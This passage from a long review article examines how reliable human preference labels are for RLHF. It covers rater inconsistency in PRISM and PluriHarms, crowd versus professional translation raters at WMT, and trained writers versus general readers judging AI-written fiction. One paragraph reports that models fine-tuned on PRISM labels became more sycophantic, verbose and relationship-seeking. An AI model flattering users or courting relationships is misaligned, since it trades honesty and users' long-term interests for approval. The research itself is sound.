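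The paper also reports that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs. This figure seems to come from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs in the appendix, at the same similarity threshold. That pool matches ratings by prompt, and PRISM participants saw several answers to each prompt, so many of its pairs probably compare scores for different answers.

### The same answer, scored again

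For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the inconsistent PRISM pairs with the same prompt, answer and model. This left 44 cases, in which the scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. In the most extreme case, a participant typed "Hello", the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the participant scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers then classified each case by hand, considering the type of content, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores, whether different standards conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. They judged 25 cases to be non-attitudes, 14 to be constructed preferences, four to be measurement artifacts and one to be a genuine but unsettled preference. One person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers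 classified this as a constructed preference because the answer can be seen as balanced or as evasive. One of the measurement artifacts was an answer that only repeated the user's question and received scores of 47 and 1.

Ghafouri and colleagues stress that inconsistent responses to generic content, such as greetings, were all non-attitudes, while those to value-laden content were mostly constructed preferences. The definitions nearly guarantee this result, because a case counts as a non-attitude largely when the coder cannot imagine a preference about its content, and few people can imagine one about a greeting. The 44 cases also can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers had already removed every consistent response. The paper's main concern is value judgments, but only four of the 44 cases involved value-laden content, while 26 involved generic or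 factual exchanges.

It is also unclear how much time passed between the two scores. In later turns, PRISM participants rated two samples from one model, and when the samples were identical, both appeared on screen together. Several of the paper's examples, such as a user thanking the model for its advice, clearly come from the middle of a conversation. A person who gives 100 and 50 to identical answers side by side has probably not changed their mind. Four of the paper's nine PRISM examples include a score of exactly 50, the middle of the scale, which would fit a rater who judged one copy and barely moved the slider for the other. That would make some of the non-attitudes measurement artifacts.

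Kirk and colleagues had already looked at repeated answers and found much smaller differences. In 44 sets, different from the 44 above, a participant had rated identical answers to the same prompt, usually because two related models had written the same thing. The median gap was 1 point and the mean 5.8. One participant scored three identical replies to "hello" 97, 93 and 97. Participants could usually see the copies together, so the small gaps measure how precisely people use a slider, not whether their opinions last. But Kirk and colleagues did not select these sets for inconsistency, so the sets reflect ordinary behaviour better than the extreme cases do. When different participants rated the same exchange, the average gap was 35 points.

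### The same request in other words

PluriHarms contains no identical prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues used it to test sensitivity to wording. They judged three of the seven prompt pairs to be equivalent requests. On these pairs, a rater's two scores differed by 15 points or less in 70.8% of cases, by 16 to 30 points in 12.5%, and by more than 30 points in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for help manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

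The three pairs behaved differently.

| Pair | Average scores | Responses more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor sabotage | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |

The wording pushed raters in a common direction only in the reactor pair, where the 15-point shift is a systematic error. In the app pair, individual differences were large but cancelled out, as random errors would. Both technical pairs had far more large gaps than the question about executives, and many raters probably lacked the knowledge to see that two technical phrasings meant the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that people without relevant expertise may produce non-attitudes when judging the harm of technical content.

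Which prompts count as equivalent is open to dispute. Embeddings match texts on similar topics, so this search also paired prompts that differed in the victim's age or in how graphic the violence was. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent and which prompt in each remaining pair should score higher. Li and colleagues created their prompts by asking a language model for 11 versions of each original, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two versions of any original. Some similar pairs may therefore be versions that the model wrote to differ in harm.

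On the four pairs with an expected difference, 7.9% of responses went in the opposite direction by more than 15 points. One rater scored a story about children tormenting a cat at 100 and a more graphic version at 6. Ghafouri and colleagues consider this a non-attitude, though they admit that a rater who was confused about the scale could give the same scores.

### Removing the less consistent raters

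Ghafouri and colleagues also asked whether inconsistency changes the result when developers combine ratings, using a different measure of consistency. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept the theme labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and theme, they divided the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance expected from the same number of that rater's scores drawn at random. They treated a low ratio as a sign of consistency.

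Raters with ratios below the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the others. According to the paper, filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A simulation in the appendix drew five raters at a time and took their majority verdict, with 50 as the cutoff for harm. The verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (about 11%) when all five raters came from the more consistent half, and on 11 prompts when they came from the less consistent half. These add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the paper's 18.6% may combine the two results.

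A low ratio does not show that a person would give the same score again. Suppose one rater gives every self-harm prompt 90 and every privacy prompt 10, while another gives mild prompts 10 and severe prompts 90 in both themes. The first rater's ratio is near 0 and the second's is near 1, even though the second paid closer attention to each prompt. PluriHarms mixes mild and severe prompts by design, so the measure may penalize raters who tell them apart.

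Li and colleagues also aimed to draw 64% of their prompts from the middle three of the 11 harm levels, where small changes can easily flip a majority. Any group of 50 raters might therefore have changed some verdicts. The simulation would need to compare the consistent half with randomly chosen halves to show that inconsistency was responsible.

### Can a noise model handle it?

A defender of ordinary RLHF can reply that a richer noise model can handle people's inconsistency, for example by adding item effects to each rater's reliability factor. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models could fit much of the inconsistency. They also accept that some of it is informative, since a reward model can reasonably learn a weak preference for A if a person picks A over B in 75% of contexts. In a Bradley–Terry model, that preference is a reward difference of about 1.1.

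They reply that the four categories call for different actions. A developer should drop a non-attitude, but rewrite the question that produced a constructed preference and repair the task that produced an artifact. A noise model can give less weight to a label from a confusing question, but it doesn't fix the question. They also argue that the errors lean towards permissive judgments and so will not average out, though this argument depends on the theme ratio.

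There is a stronger case for asking raters the same question again than for rejecting noise models. When each rater labels an item only once, a noise model can mistake an expert who disagrees with the others for someone who is guessing. Repeating the item helps distinguish the two, because a guesser will often change the answer and an expert usually won't. A noise model could then use the repeated labels.

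Inattention might explain many of the inconsistencies more simply. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and that it varies with content and wording. But passing a check does not guarantee attention on every item. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), a study in which people compared videos, reports that in the researchers' experience, low-confidence answers on platforms such as Prolific often come from disengaged or hurried participants rather than real uncertainty. Both PRISM and PluriHarms recruited through Prolific.

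Even with these errors, the PRISM scores contain useful information. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), new raters who read PRISM responses gave average scores within half a point of the original participants' scores. Raters who heard the responses scored them about 7 points higher than the original participants. Averaging removed much of the individual noise but not the effect of hearing the responses rather than reading them.

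Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether removing the inconsistent raters would improve a reward model, and they say the question remains open. But a language model can learn something from the unfiltered labels, as a separate experiment shows. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back two years later to talk to four models without knowing which was which. The participants preferred models fine-tuned on PRISM labels to the original model and to one that only received a description of the user. Tuning the model to each person's own labels added little to training on everyone's labels together. Individual labels may have been too noisy to reveal much about each person, or the participants may have wanted similar things.

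Most of the evidence on inconsistency is about scores, but reward models usually learn from choices. A rater in a generous mood who gives both answers 20 extra points still prefers the same answer, but the preference can flip if only one score moves. Kirk and colleagues recommend treating PRISM scores less than 5 to 10 points apart as a tie, which protects against small slips of the slider but not the larger gaps.

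### Checking raters in a new project

A developer collecting new labels can directly test whether each rater makes the same side-by-side choice twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and in another session if possible. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 project. Stiennon and colleagues' repeated comparisons instead showed whether their labelers' standards drifted as a group.

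They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to identify raters who guess but not to rank the others precisely. If a developer requires 15 matching choices out of 20, a rater who guesses on every comparison has about a 2% chance of passing, while a rater who repeats their choice 80% of the time has about a 20% chance of failing.

Framing checks require more preparation because the developer has to write a second version of 10% to 15% of the items, with different wording but the same meaning. "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" would not be a valid pair, because the second also asks about completeness. Showing the two versions to different raters tests whether wording shifts the average rating. To test whether it changes an individual's judgment, the developer has to show both versions to the same person, preferably days apart.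 Reversing the order of two answers tests whether a rater favors one position. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend an "unsure" option, so that people without a preference don't have to invent one.

### Consistent and still wrong

A rater can pass all of these checks and still measure the wrong thing. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each may give the same answer every time, but their labels measure three different qualities. The researchers call this measurement non-invariance, and repeating the question cannot reveal it.

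Detecting whether raters read the instructions differently takes other methods. A developer can interview raters about how they understood the question, or compare groups whose ratings are similar overall and look for items on which they differ. If raters disagree because they want different things from a model, the developer might personalize it, but if they read the instructions differently, the developer should rewrite the instructions.

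People can also share an interpretation and consistently reward something that does them little good. In *PRISM-X*, the fine-tuned models became more sycophantic, more verbose and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. Kirk and colleagues found that people reward these traits in short conversations, and warn that the long-term effects may be harmful. A retest could show that a participant prefers the flattering answer, but not whether the answer was correct or whether the participant knew enough to tell.

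## Translation: crowd workers against professional translators

Translation is a good test of whether raters know enough to judge, because anyone who reads both languages can check a translation against its source. Researchers have compared crowd workers with professional translators on a large scale, mostly using data from WMT, an annual conference whose organizers collect translations from competing systems and recruit people to rate them. The ratings were collected to evaluate systems, not to train them with RLHF, and most are scores or marked errors rather than choices between two answers. But they show how judgments of the same texts change with the rater.

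### How marked errors become a score

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) made the largest early comparison, using news translations from WMT's 2020 competition. It covered ten German translations of each of 1,418 English segments (one or more sentences each) and ten English translations of each of 2,000 Chinese segments. Humans wrote three of the ten German translations and two of the ten English ones.

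WMT already had ratings from 0 to 100 for most of these translations. For Chinese to English, crowd workers rated each translation by comparing it with a human reference translation, so they did not need to read Chinese. For English to German, the raters were researchers and translators, although the paper often calls all of WMT's raters crowd workers.

Freitag and colleagues hired six professional translators per language pair to mark errors under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for classifying translation errors. With the whole document in view, the translators highlighted up to five errors per segment and gave each a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. A major error, which may mislead the reader, adds 5 points to the segment's total. A minor error, which is noticeable but harmless, adds 1 point, or 0.1 if it is a punctuation error. A segment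 too garbled to analyze gets 25 points. The segment's score is the average of three translators' totals, and lower is better.

Suppose a German newspaper writes "Der Minister hat den Vorwurf gestern nicht bestritten" (the minister did not deny the accusation yesterday), and a system produces "The minister denied yesterday the accusation" without a full stop. One translator marks the missing "not" (5 points), the word order (1) and the missing full stop (0.1), for a total of 6.1. Another ignores the full stop and gives 6, and a third marks only the missing "not" and gives 5. The score is the average, 5.7. Someone who read only the English would see a slightly clumsy sentence and might rate it highly.

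Freitag and colleagues chose the weight of 5 for major errors by trying weights from 1 to 10 and keeping the one that best combined stable rankings with clear differences between systems. They did not ask readers how much worse a major error is than a minor one.

### Changing the rater, then the method

The professionals who used MQM differed from WMT's raters in training and scoring method, and partly in what they could see. To separate these factors, Freitag and colleagues also collected simple scores from 0 to 6 from crowd workers and from a different group of six professionals. Both groups could scroll through the whole document.

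The table compares each ranking of the translations with the MQM ranking, using Kendall's tau calculated from the published ranks. Tau is the share of pairs of translations in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The last two columns cover one human translation in each language pair.

| Ratings | Tau, English to German | Tau, Chinese to English | Rank of a human paraphrase (German) | Rank of a human translation (English) |
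|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT, 0–100 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 10th of 10 | 9th of 9 |
| Crowd workers, 0–6 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 5th | 7th |
| Professionals, 0–6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 3rd | 2nd |
| Professionals, MQM | – | – | 3rd | 2nd |

Freitag and colleagues describe the correlation between WMT and MQM scores as low for German and negative for Chinese to English. The negative correlation is due to the human translation, which WMT's crowd workers ranked last. The Pearson correlation between the average scores is −0.69, but it rises to 0.28 when that translation is excluded.

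The effect of the rater is clearest in the two groups that used the 0–6 scale. The crowd gave the best German translation an average of 5.31 and the worst 4.85, while professionals gave them 5.16 and 3.32. The crowd seems to have missed much of what was wrong with the weaker translations, a systematic error that more crowd ratings would not have removed. Among professionals, switching from simple scores to MQM barely changed the ranking, so the choice of rater mattered far more than the scoring method. However, random noise may explain part of the crowd's low tau, because each segment had three professional ratings and only one crowd rating. The study can't isolate the effect of context, since none of its conditions hid the surrounding text.

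Linguists produced the German paraphrase by rewording an existing translation as freely as they could. WMT's researchers and translators ranked it last, while the paid crowd ranked it fifth. These rankings complicate the interpretation of Freitag and colleagues, who take the paraphrase's low rank as a sign that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to rate.

Freitag and colleagues recommend MQM partly because it shows a larger gap between human and machine translations. Some of the difference is due to MQM's longer scale. For Chinese to English, the gap between the second human translation and the best machine translation is 58% of the range from best to worst under both MQM and simple scores. For German, the gap between the lowest-ranked human translation and the best machine translation is 27% of the range under MQM and 20% under simple scores.

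These results are averages over many segments, but a preference label applies to a single answer. On individual segments, the rank correlation (tau) between the professionals' simple scores and MQM was only about 0.5. Professionals also differed in severity. Among the six who marked Chinese-to-English errors, the harshest gave 6.27 error points per segment and the mildest gave 3.50.

### When automatic metrics beat the raters

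WMT also runs a competition for automatic metrics, which are programs that score translations. Almost all of these metrics matched the MQM ranking of machine systems better than WMT's human ratings did. The average metric had a tau of 0.64 for German and 0.44 for Chinese to English, while WMT's ratings had 0.33 and 0.29, calculated from the published ranks. Metrics that use a pretrained language model's representations of meaning tended to do somewhat better than those that compare surface features. But chrF, which counts shared strings of characters, reached 0.8 for German.

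The metrics were much worse at rating good human translations. When Freitag and colleagues added these, the metrics' average tau with MQM fell to 0.12 for German and 0.16 for Chinese to English. The metrics also did not beat every group of crowd workers. By the published ranks, the crowd workers who used the 0–6 scale reached a tau of 0.81 on the German machine systems, but only 0.14 on the Chinese-to-English ones.

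WMT also collected too few ratings. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking takes 951 MQM ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. WMT had roughly 670 and 1,720, spread over different documents for different systems. Even professional translators would have struggled to rank the systems reliably with so few ratings.

### Had machines matched human translators?

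WMT's ratings had also supported claims that machines translated as well as people. In the 2019 results, a Facebook system beat the human translation from English to German and matched it from English to Russian and from German to English. Toral (2020) tested these claims in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* using side-by-side rankings, which are closer to preference labels than WMT's scores. Evaluators saw the neighbouring sentences and could open the full document. Those who weren't translators were native speakers of the target language with advanced knowledge of the source language, so they were better qualified than many crowd workers.

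| Direction | Translators preferring human / machine | Non-translators preferring human / machine |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 36.9% / 34.9% | 36.7% / 42.3% |
| English to Russian | 42.3% / 34.4% | 45.5% / 35.8% |
| German to English, WMT's reference translation | 39% / 40% and 42% / 46% | 22% / 59% |
| German to English, another human translation | 46% / 34% and 57% / 35% | 19% / 66% |

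The remaining answers were ties. The German-to-English rows show the two translators' results separately. Neither difference in the first row is statistically significant, so Toral accepted parity for English to German but rejected the claim that the machine was better. For English to Russian, both groups preferred the human translation. Professional training therefore can't explain why this result differs from WMT's, but the fuller context or the side-by-side comparison might.

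The split is sharpest for German to English, though only one non-translator took part. WMT's raters had scored the machine's output and a human translation by comparing each with a second human translation, the reference. The reference was worded more like the machine's output than like the scored human translation, which may have lowered the human translation's score. Toral's two translators preferred the scored human translation to both the machine's output and the reference. They also agreed with each other more (kappa 0.32) than either did with the non-translator (0.11 and 0.13).

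### Raters at WMT in 2025 and 2026

These studies describe older systems and an older rating method. According to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), WMT's direct scores, available for 2015 to 2023, came from mostly non-expert raters. In 2024 WMT introduced Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which raters mark errors as major or minor, without classifying them by type, and then score the segment from 0 to 100. The marking is meant to make raters notice errors before scoring.

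Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report results for 16 language pairs, 14 rated with ESA and two with MQM. They describe the annotators as professional, but the groups varied widely. Professional translators rated Estonian and Korean, the raters for the Czech pairs included researchers and students, and a selected paid crowd of bilingual speakers rated six other pairs, including Russian and Serbian.

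In WMT, the human translation finished in the top group in five of the six language pairs rated by professional translators or linguists, but in only one of the nine other pairs that had a human translation. This fits the older finding that professionals value human translations more. However, WMT did not compare these groups on the same translations, and the languages, the competing systems and perhaps the quality of the human translations also differed.

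Raters agree more easily when the differences between systems are obvious, so higher agreement doesn't show which raters were better. The correlation between raters was 0.96 for the paid crowd judging Egyptian Arabic and 0.23 for professionals judging English to Chinese. But average scores for the Arabic systems ranged from 0.9 to 78.5, partly because many systems wrote Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, while the Chinese averages ranged only from 70.5 to 88.4.

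For Serbian, a machine translation researcher with translation experience checked the crowd's work. The raters had left non-existent words unmarked and marked correct passages as errors. They had also penalized some segments just for using the Latin alphabet, with scores from 10 to 90. The researcher then re-annotated 40 documents in nine translations. Gemini 2.5 Pro still came first, clearly ahead of the human translation, but the human translation now looked comparable to two systems officially ranked above it.

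### Training, time and the question asked

*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2025) compares rater types more closely. Two new groups judged English-to-Russian translations from WMT's 2024 competition. The in-house evaluators had advanced English but were not required to have a degree or translation experience. They used ESA with some extra examples and saw eight translations of each segment together. Thirteen professional translators used RATE, the researchers' own protocol, which has five severity levels and scores accuracy and fluency separately.

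| Raters | Median time per segment and system | Errors per segment | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT's raters | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| In-house evaluators | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 1.68 |
| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 1.74 |

The in-house evaluators reported almost as many major errors as the professionals, which suggests that people without a translator's training can find many serious errors if they take their time. However, the evaluators covered only 52% of the errors that the professionals marked. WMT's raters covered 21%, and an automatic checker based on GPT-4o covered 44%. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can objectively measure the quality of such annotations, so some of the extra marks may reflect personal taste.

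The in-house evaluators ranked the human translation third, and it stayed third when three of them rated every segment. The professionals' combined score put it first, but only because they scored it highest for fluency. Their accuracy scores also put it third, behind the same two systems. ESA's scale mainly measures how much of the meaning survives, so in this case what the raters were asked to judge mattered more than their qualifications. The result also shows how much machine translation has improved, since in 2020 most of the human translators' advantage was in accuracy.

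Newer work tests automatic evaluators against several levels of human expertise. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) reports an evaluator that detects errors about as well as experts and ranks translations better than assessors, at roughly a twentieth of the cost of expert annotation. For its 2026 competition, WMT (2026) plans contrastive human evaluation, in which raters judge several translations together, with the document as context. It also encourages reference translators to start from machine output, and many language pairs will have no human reference at all. Both changes will make it harder to use WMT's data to compare human translators with machines.

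### From evaluation to training

WMT collects its labels for evaluation, but they can still influence a model's training through metrics. MetricX is trained on both the mostly non-expert scores and the MQM labels, and some developers use learned metrics as rewards in reinforcement learning. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system trained this way, came first in the 2025 automatic ranking for all but one language pair. Human raters usually ranked it lower, and placed it eighth for English to Japanese. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that training on automatic metrics may explain the difference.

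Error marking can also miss what makes a translation good. Literary texts received the highest scores in 2025, perhaps partly because the organizers had not selected them for difficulty. Another possible reason, according to Kocmi and colleagues, is that raters looking for errors may give a high score to a translation that has none but loses the author's voice or is less enjoyable to read.

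## Literary prose: trained writers against general readers

When trained readers and the public disagree about a paragraph of fiction, nobody can look up who is right, whereas a translator can check a doubtful passage against the source text. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) measured how far the two groups differ. They were mainly interested in copyright law, but they collected judgments in the same form as preference labels. They preregistered the study, filing their hypotheses and planned analysis in a public registry.

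### The same excerpts for both groups

The task was to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 admired authors, such as Han Kang or Margaret Atwood. For each author, three people and three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote one excerpt each. They all worked from the same prompt, which contained 20 passages by the author, a description of the author's style and a summary of the scene to write.

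For a second test, the researchers bought the works of 30 living authors and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's work to turn a summary of a passage into the passage itself. They left out of the training data the passages that the models would have to write in the test, then compared one new model-written excerpt per author with the three human-written ones.

The 28 writers of the human excerpts also served as expert readers, though none judged their own work. Almost all of them held or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the standard American degree in creative writing. They earned $75 to $100 for every ten comparisons. The general readers were 516 college-educated people from the US and the UK, recruited through Prolific and paid about $15 an hour.

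Readers answered one of two questions. For quality, they chose the better-written excerpt. For style, they also saw the original passage and chose the excerpt that was closer to its voice. The researchers did not tell them which excerpts came from a model. Readers had to justify each choice in two or three sentences, and the researchers excluded people who rushed or had AI write their reasons. Three trained readers and about 20 general readers judged each pair on each question, making 10,920 judgments in total.

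### Who preferred what

The study reports odds ratios, which here divide the odds that a reader picks the AI excerpt by the odds that the reader picks the human one. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and higher numbers favor AI. Because the two odds are reciprocals, the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds of picking AI, which makes preferences look stronger than they are. For example, a ratio of 8.16 means that readers chose AI about 74% of the time. The table gives both the ratios and the percentages.

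| Readers | Question | Prompted AI: odds ratio (share choosing AI) | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio (share choosing AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Trained writers | Quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers | Style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers | Quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

When the models had only a prompt, the trained readers clearly preferred the human excerpts for both style and writing quality. General readers saw no difference in style and thought the AI excerpts were better written. Chakrabarty and colleagues point to a similar result in a 2026 *New York Times* quiz, in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.

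After the AI was fine-tuned, both groups preferred its writing, general readers by a wider margin. The trained readers' preference on quality is the least certain of these results. Its 95% confidence interval, about 52% to 63%, accounts for the same person judging many pairs but not for there being only 30 AI excerpts.

### Two reward models

Nobody trained a reward model on these judgments, but the Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough idea of what one would learn. A reward model that could distinguish only between human excerpts and prompted AI excerpts would score the AI excerpts about 1.02 points lower than the human ones if it learned from the trained readers' labels, and 0.30 points higher if it learned from the general readers' labels. Training a language model against the first reward model would move it away from typical chatbot prose, and training it against the second would move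 it further towards that prose.

In a mixed pool, each group's share of the labels determines whether the human or AI excerpts score higher. If each group supplied half, the human excerpts would lead by about 0.32 points. In the study's own proportions, with three trained readers to every 19 general readers, the AI excerpts would lead by about 0.13. The trained readers would need to supply roughly a quarter of the labels for the human excerpts to lead. A developer could therefore reverse which excerpts the reward favors by changing the recruitment budget, even if every rater's preferences stayed the same.

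The conflict wouldn't necessarily last, because both reward models would favor the fine-tuned AI excerpts, by 0.31 points with the trained readers' labels and 0.85 with the general readers'. But Chakrabarty and colleagues produced those excerpts by training a model on books. A language model that started from ordinary chatbot prose and learned only from general readers' labels might never write prose that both groups prefer. RLHF also usually compares two AI answers, so the size of the effect would depend on how much those answers differ in the qualities the two groups disagree about.

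### Poor agreement, clear lean

The trained readers agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. On prompted AI, their kappa was 0.58 for style and 0.41 for quality, compared with 0.10 and 0.08 for general readers. General readers as a group still preferred AI for quality, choosing it 57% of the time, with a confidence interval of about 55% to 59%, when guessing would give 50%. A developer who used agreement to screen labels would probably reject theirs as noise and lose that preference.

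Both results can be true at once. If every reader judged each pair by tossing a coin weighted to pick AI 57% of the time, two readers would make the same choice on 0.57² + 0.43², or 51%, of pairs. This is the agreement expected by chance, so kappa would be zero. But 19 readers judging each of 150 pairs make 2,850 judgments, enough to show the preference for AI clearly. Kappa measures whether readers respond alike to particular pairs, so a preference that is equally weak on every pair doesn't raise it.

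The same numbers could also come from readers with firm but opposing preferences, rather than a faint preference they all share. If 57% of readers always chose AI and 43% always chose the human excerpt, two random readers would still agree on 51% of pairs and kappa would still be zero. A reward model would learn the same 0.30-point gap in both cases. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher has to follow each reader's choices across several pairs.

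Majority voting would exaggerate the readers' lean toward the AI excerpts. If 19 of the coin-tossing readers judged each pair, the majority would choose the AI excerpt in nearly three quarters of the pairs.

When the AI was fine-tuned, the trained readers split fairly evenly on quality, choosing the AI excerpt 58% of the time, but their agreement with one another rose to a kappa of 0.67. They must therefore have agreed about which excerpts were good, whoever had written them. General readers' kappa on the same question was 0.12.

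### What put the trained readers off

One scene, in the style of the novelist Tony Tulathimutte, is about a man who comes out as gay in an email to everyone he knows and is disappointed when nobody minds. GPT-4o's prompted version compares the man's draft subject lines to tarot cards and the following weeks to an overcooked noodle, and it ends by explaining the anticlimax the reader has just read. All three trained readers chose the human version. Two singled out the tarot cards, two singled out the noodle, and two complained about the ending.

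The fine-tuned model's version is crude, funny and full of internet slang. All three trained readers preferred it to the same human excerpt and praised its narrative voice. A general reader who judged this pair for a companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), found the AI version hard to follow and preferred the clearer human one.

Chakrabarty and colleagues used Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, to try to measure what the trained readers were reacting to. It flagged 97% of the prompted AI excerpts, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. In the first test, the odds that trained readers would choose an excerpt for style fell by a factor of 6.3 from the lowest Pangram score to the highest. This is the same odds ratio, 0.16, as in the comparison between human and AI text. The analysis mostly repeats that comparison,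 because nearly all human excerpts scored close to 0 and nearly all prompted AI excerpts scored close to 1.

The density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram's score and the trained readers' choices. Claude Opus 4.1 listed possible clichés in each excerpt, and two of the researchers independently marked the real ones. A phrase counted only if both marked it. Cliché density and two other features of the writing together accounted for 25.4%, which leaves most of the link unexplained. After fine-tuning, the share due to clichés fell to 1.3%, which was not statistically different from zero. General readers did not penalize detectable AI text in either test.

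Fine-tuning also seems to have weakened the link between trained readers' judgments of style and quality. The correlation between their choices on the two was 0.64 for prompted AI and 0.39 for fine-tuned AI, while for general readers it fell only from 0.52 to 0.45. The researchers suggest that obvious signs of AI had lowered trained readers' opinions of both style and quality, and that without those signs, they could judge the two separately.

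Some of the improvement may have come from editing. The researchers had GPT-4o correct grammar, awkward phrasing and logical slips in the fine-tuned excerpts, whereas the human excerpt about the email still contained the misspelling "fanatasizing". The second test also covered fewer authors and only one of the three models, but the choice of model can't explain the reversal. Chakrabarty and Dhillon took the majority verdict of three trained readers on each pair and found that GPT-4o won 12% of the quality comparisons when prompted and about five times that share when fine-tuned.

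### A better eye or the taste of one school

The trained readers may have noticed faults that others missed, as the professional translators did, and their explanations support this. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that they wrote longer justifications than general readers (126 words on average against 79), quoted the text more often, and often picked out the same phrase independently. They discussed point of view, imagery and rhythm, while general readers tended to say that a passage flowed well or was easy to follow. One general reader complained about the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, which would be a mistake on the style question because he is famous for long sentences.

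Agreement among trained writers about quality doesn't necessarily show that general readers are wrong, because it may only reflect the writers' shared training. One of the writers told Chakrabarty and Dhillon that MFA students arrive having read the same books and that the degree pushes them to write "in this very specific and sort of odd way". Another compared the homogenizing effect of AI with that of American MFA programs. "Show, don't tell" was a slogan of these programs in the 1940s and 1950s, and objecting to a last line that explains the story applies the same rule. Readers from another tradition might welcome the explanation.

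The two groups may also have disagreed partly because they interpreted the question differently. Readers were asked to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness, and the screen described fluency as "natural and smooth writing", so general readers who rewarded smooth prose were following the instructions. The trained readers seem to have given more weight to effectiveness, which can cover almost any idea of good writing. Asking which passage readers would rather continue reading might have produced a different gap between the groups.

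The trained readers may have marked down prompted AI text simply because they recognized it as AI. It was easy to spot, and several of them said they were usually good at spotting AI text. One writer said afterwards that "you want to always be picking the person". The reversal after fine-tuning fits this explanation too, since fine-tuning made the AI text hard to recognize. But simple loyalty to their colleagues' prose can't explain their choices, because they preferred fine-tuned AI text to excerpts that other members of the group had written.

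The value of the trained readers' labels depends on which explanation is correct. If these readers detect weak writing, their labels are evidence about quality, and a developer should want more of them. If they share a taste particular to their group, their labels are good evidence of that taste but don't show what everyone else should read. If they were detecting AI, a reward model trained on their labels would learn to reward text that doesn't look AI-generated. A preference for the human version of the email scene is consistent with all three explanations.

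### What each kind of reader notices

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for such differences in taste across five earlier datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They described each story by 17 measurable features, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary, variety of topics and changes in emotional tone. They trained a model for each reader to predict which of two stories the reader would rate higher, and recorded how much each feature contributed to the prediction. They then used a program to sort the readers into two groups by these contributions, without including data on who was an expert.

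The groups largely matched the readers' backgrounds. Most lay readers were in one group, for whom sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading mattered most. Most critics and professional writers were in the other, for whom variety of topics, rhythm, rhetorical devices and emotional tone mattered more. The stories this second group favored were less uniformly cheerful, and their neighboring sentences were less closely linked in meaning. Literature students were spread over both groups. Predictability, which the researchers used as a rough inverse measure of originality, mattered about equally to both.

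This makes it less likely that the trained readers' taste is specific to American MFA programs, because the expert group included editors, scholars and instructors who had judged synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron and GPT-4. But no dataset had lay readers and experts judge the same stories, and the human writing the experts read was generally better than what the lay readers read.

| Readers | Human writers | How often readers favored AI |
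|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Average writers | 57.6% |
| 10 literature students | Writing students | 23.0% |
| 6 critics | Patricio Pron | 13.1% |
| 7 critics and writers | Authors of *New Yorker* stories | 2.2% |

The feature weights have the same problem. A feature can help predict a reader's choices only if it varies among the stories they read, so two readers with the same tastes could get different weights if they read different collections. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that their data show associations, not causes. The excerpts that Chakrabarty and colleagues collected would allow a fairer comparison, because both groups judged the same pairs.

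Ordinary preference training may already have moved models away from what the experts value. Marco and colleagues cite a 2024 study that rated a text as less original the more of it could be reassembled from snippets on the web. Models scored about 30% lower on this measure of originality after alignment with human preferences through methods such as RLHF. The drop is consistent with labels from people who like smooth, familiar prose, but the study did not test whether labels from trained writers would have prevented it.

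## Raters who cannot check the answer

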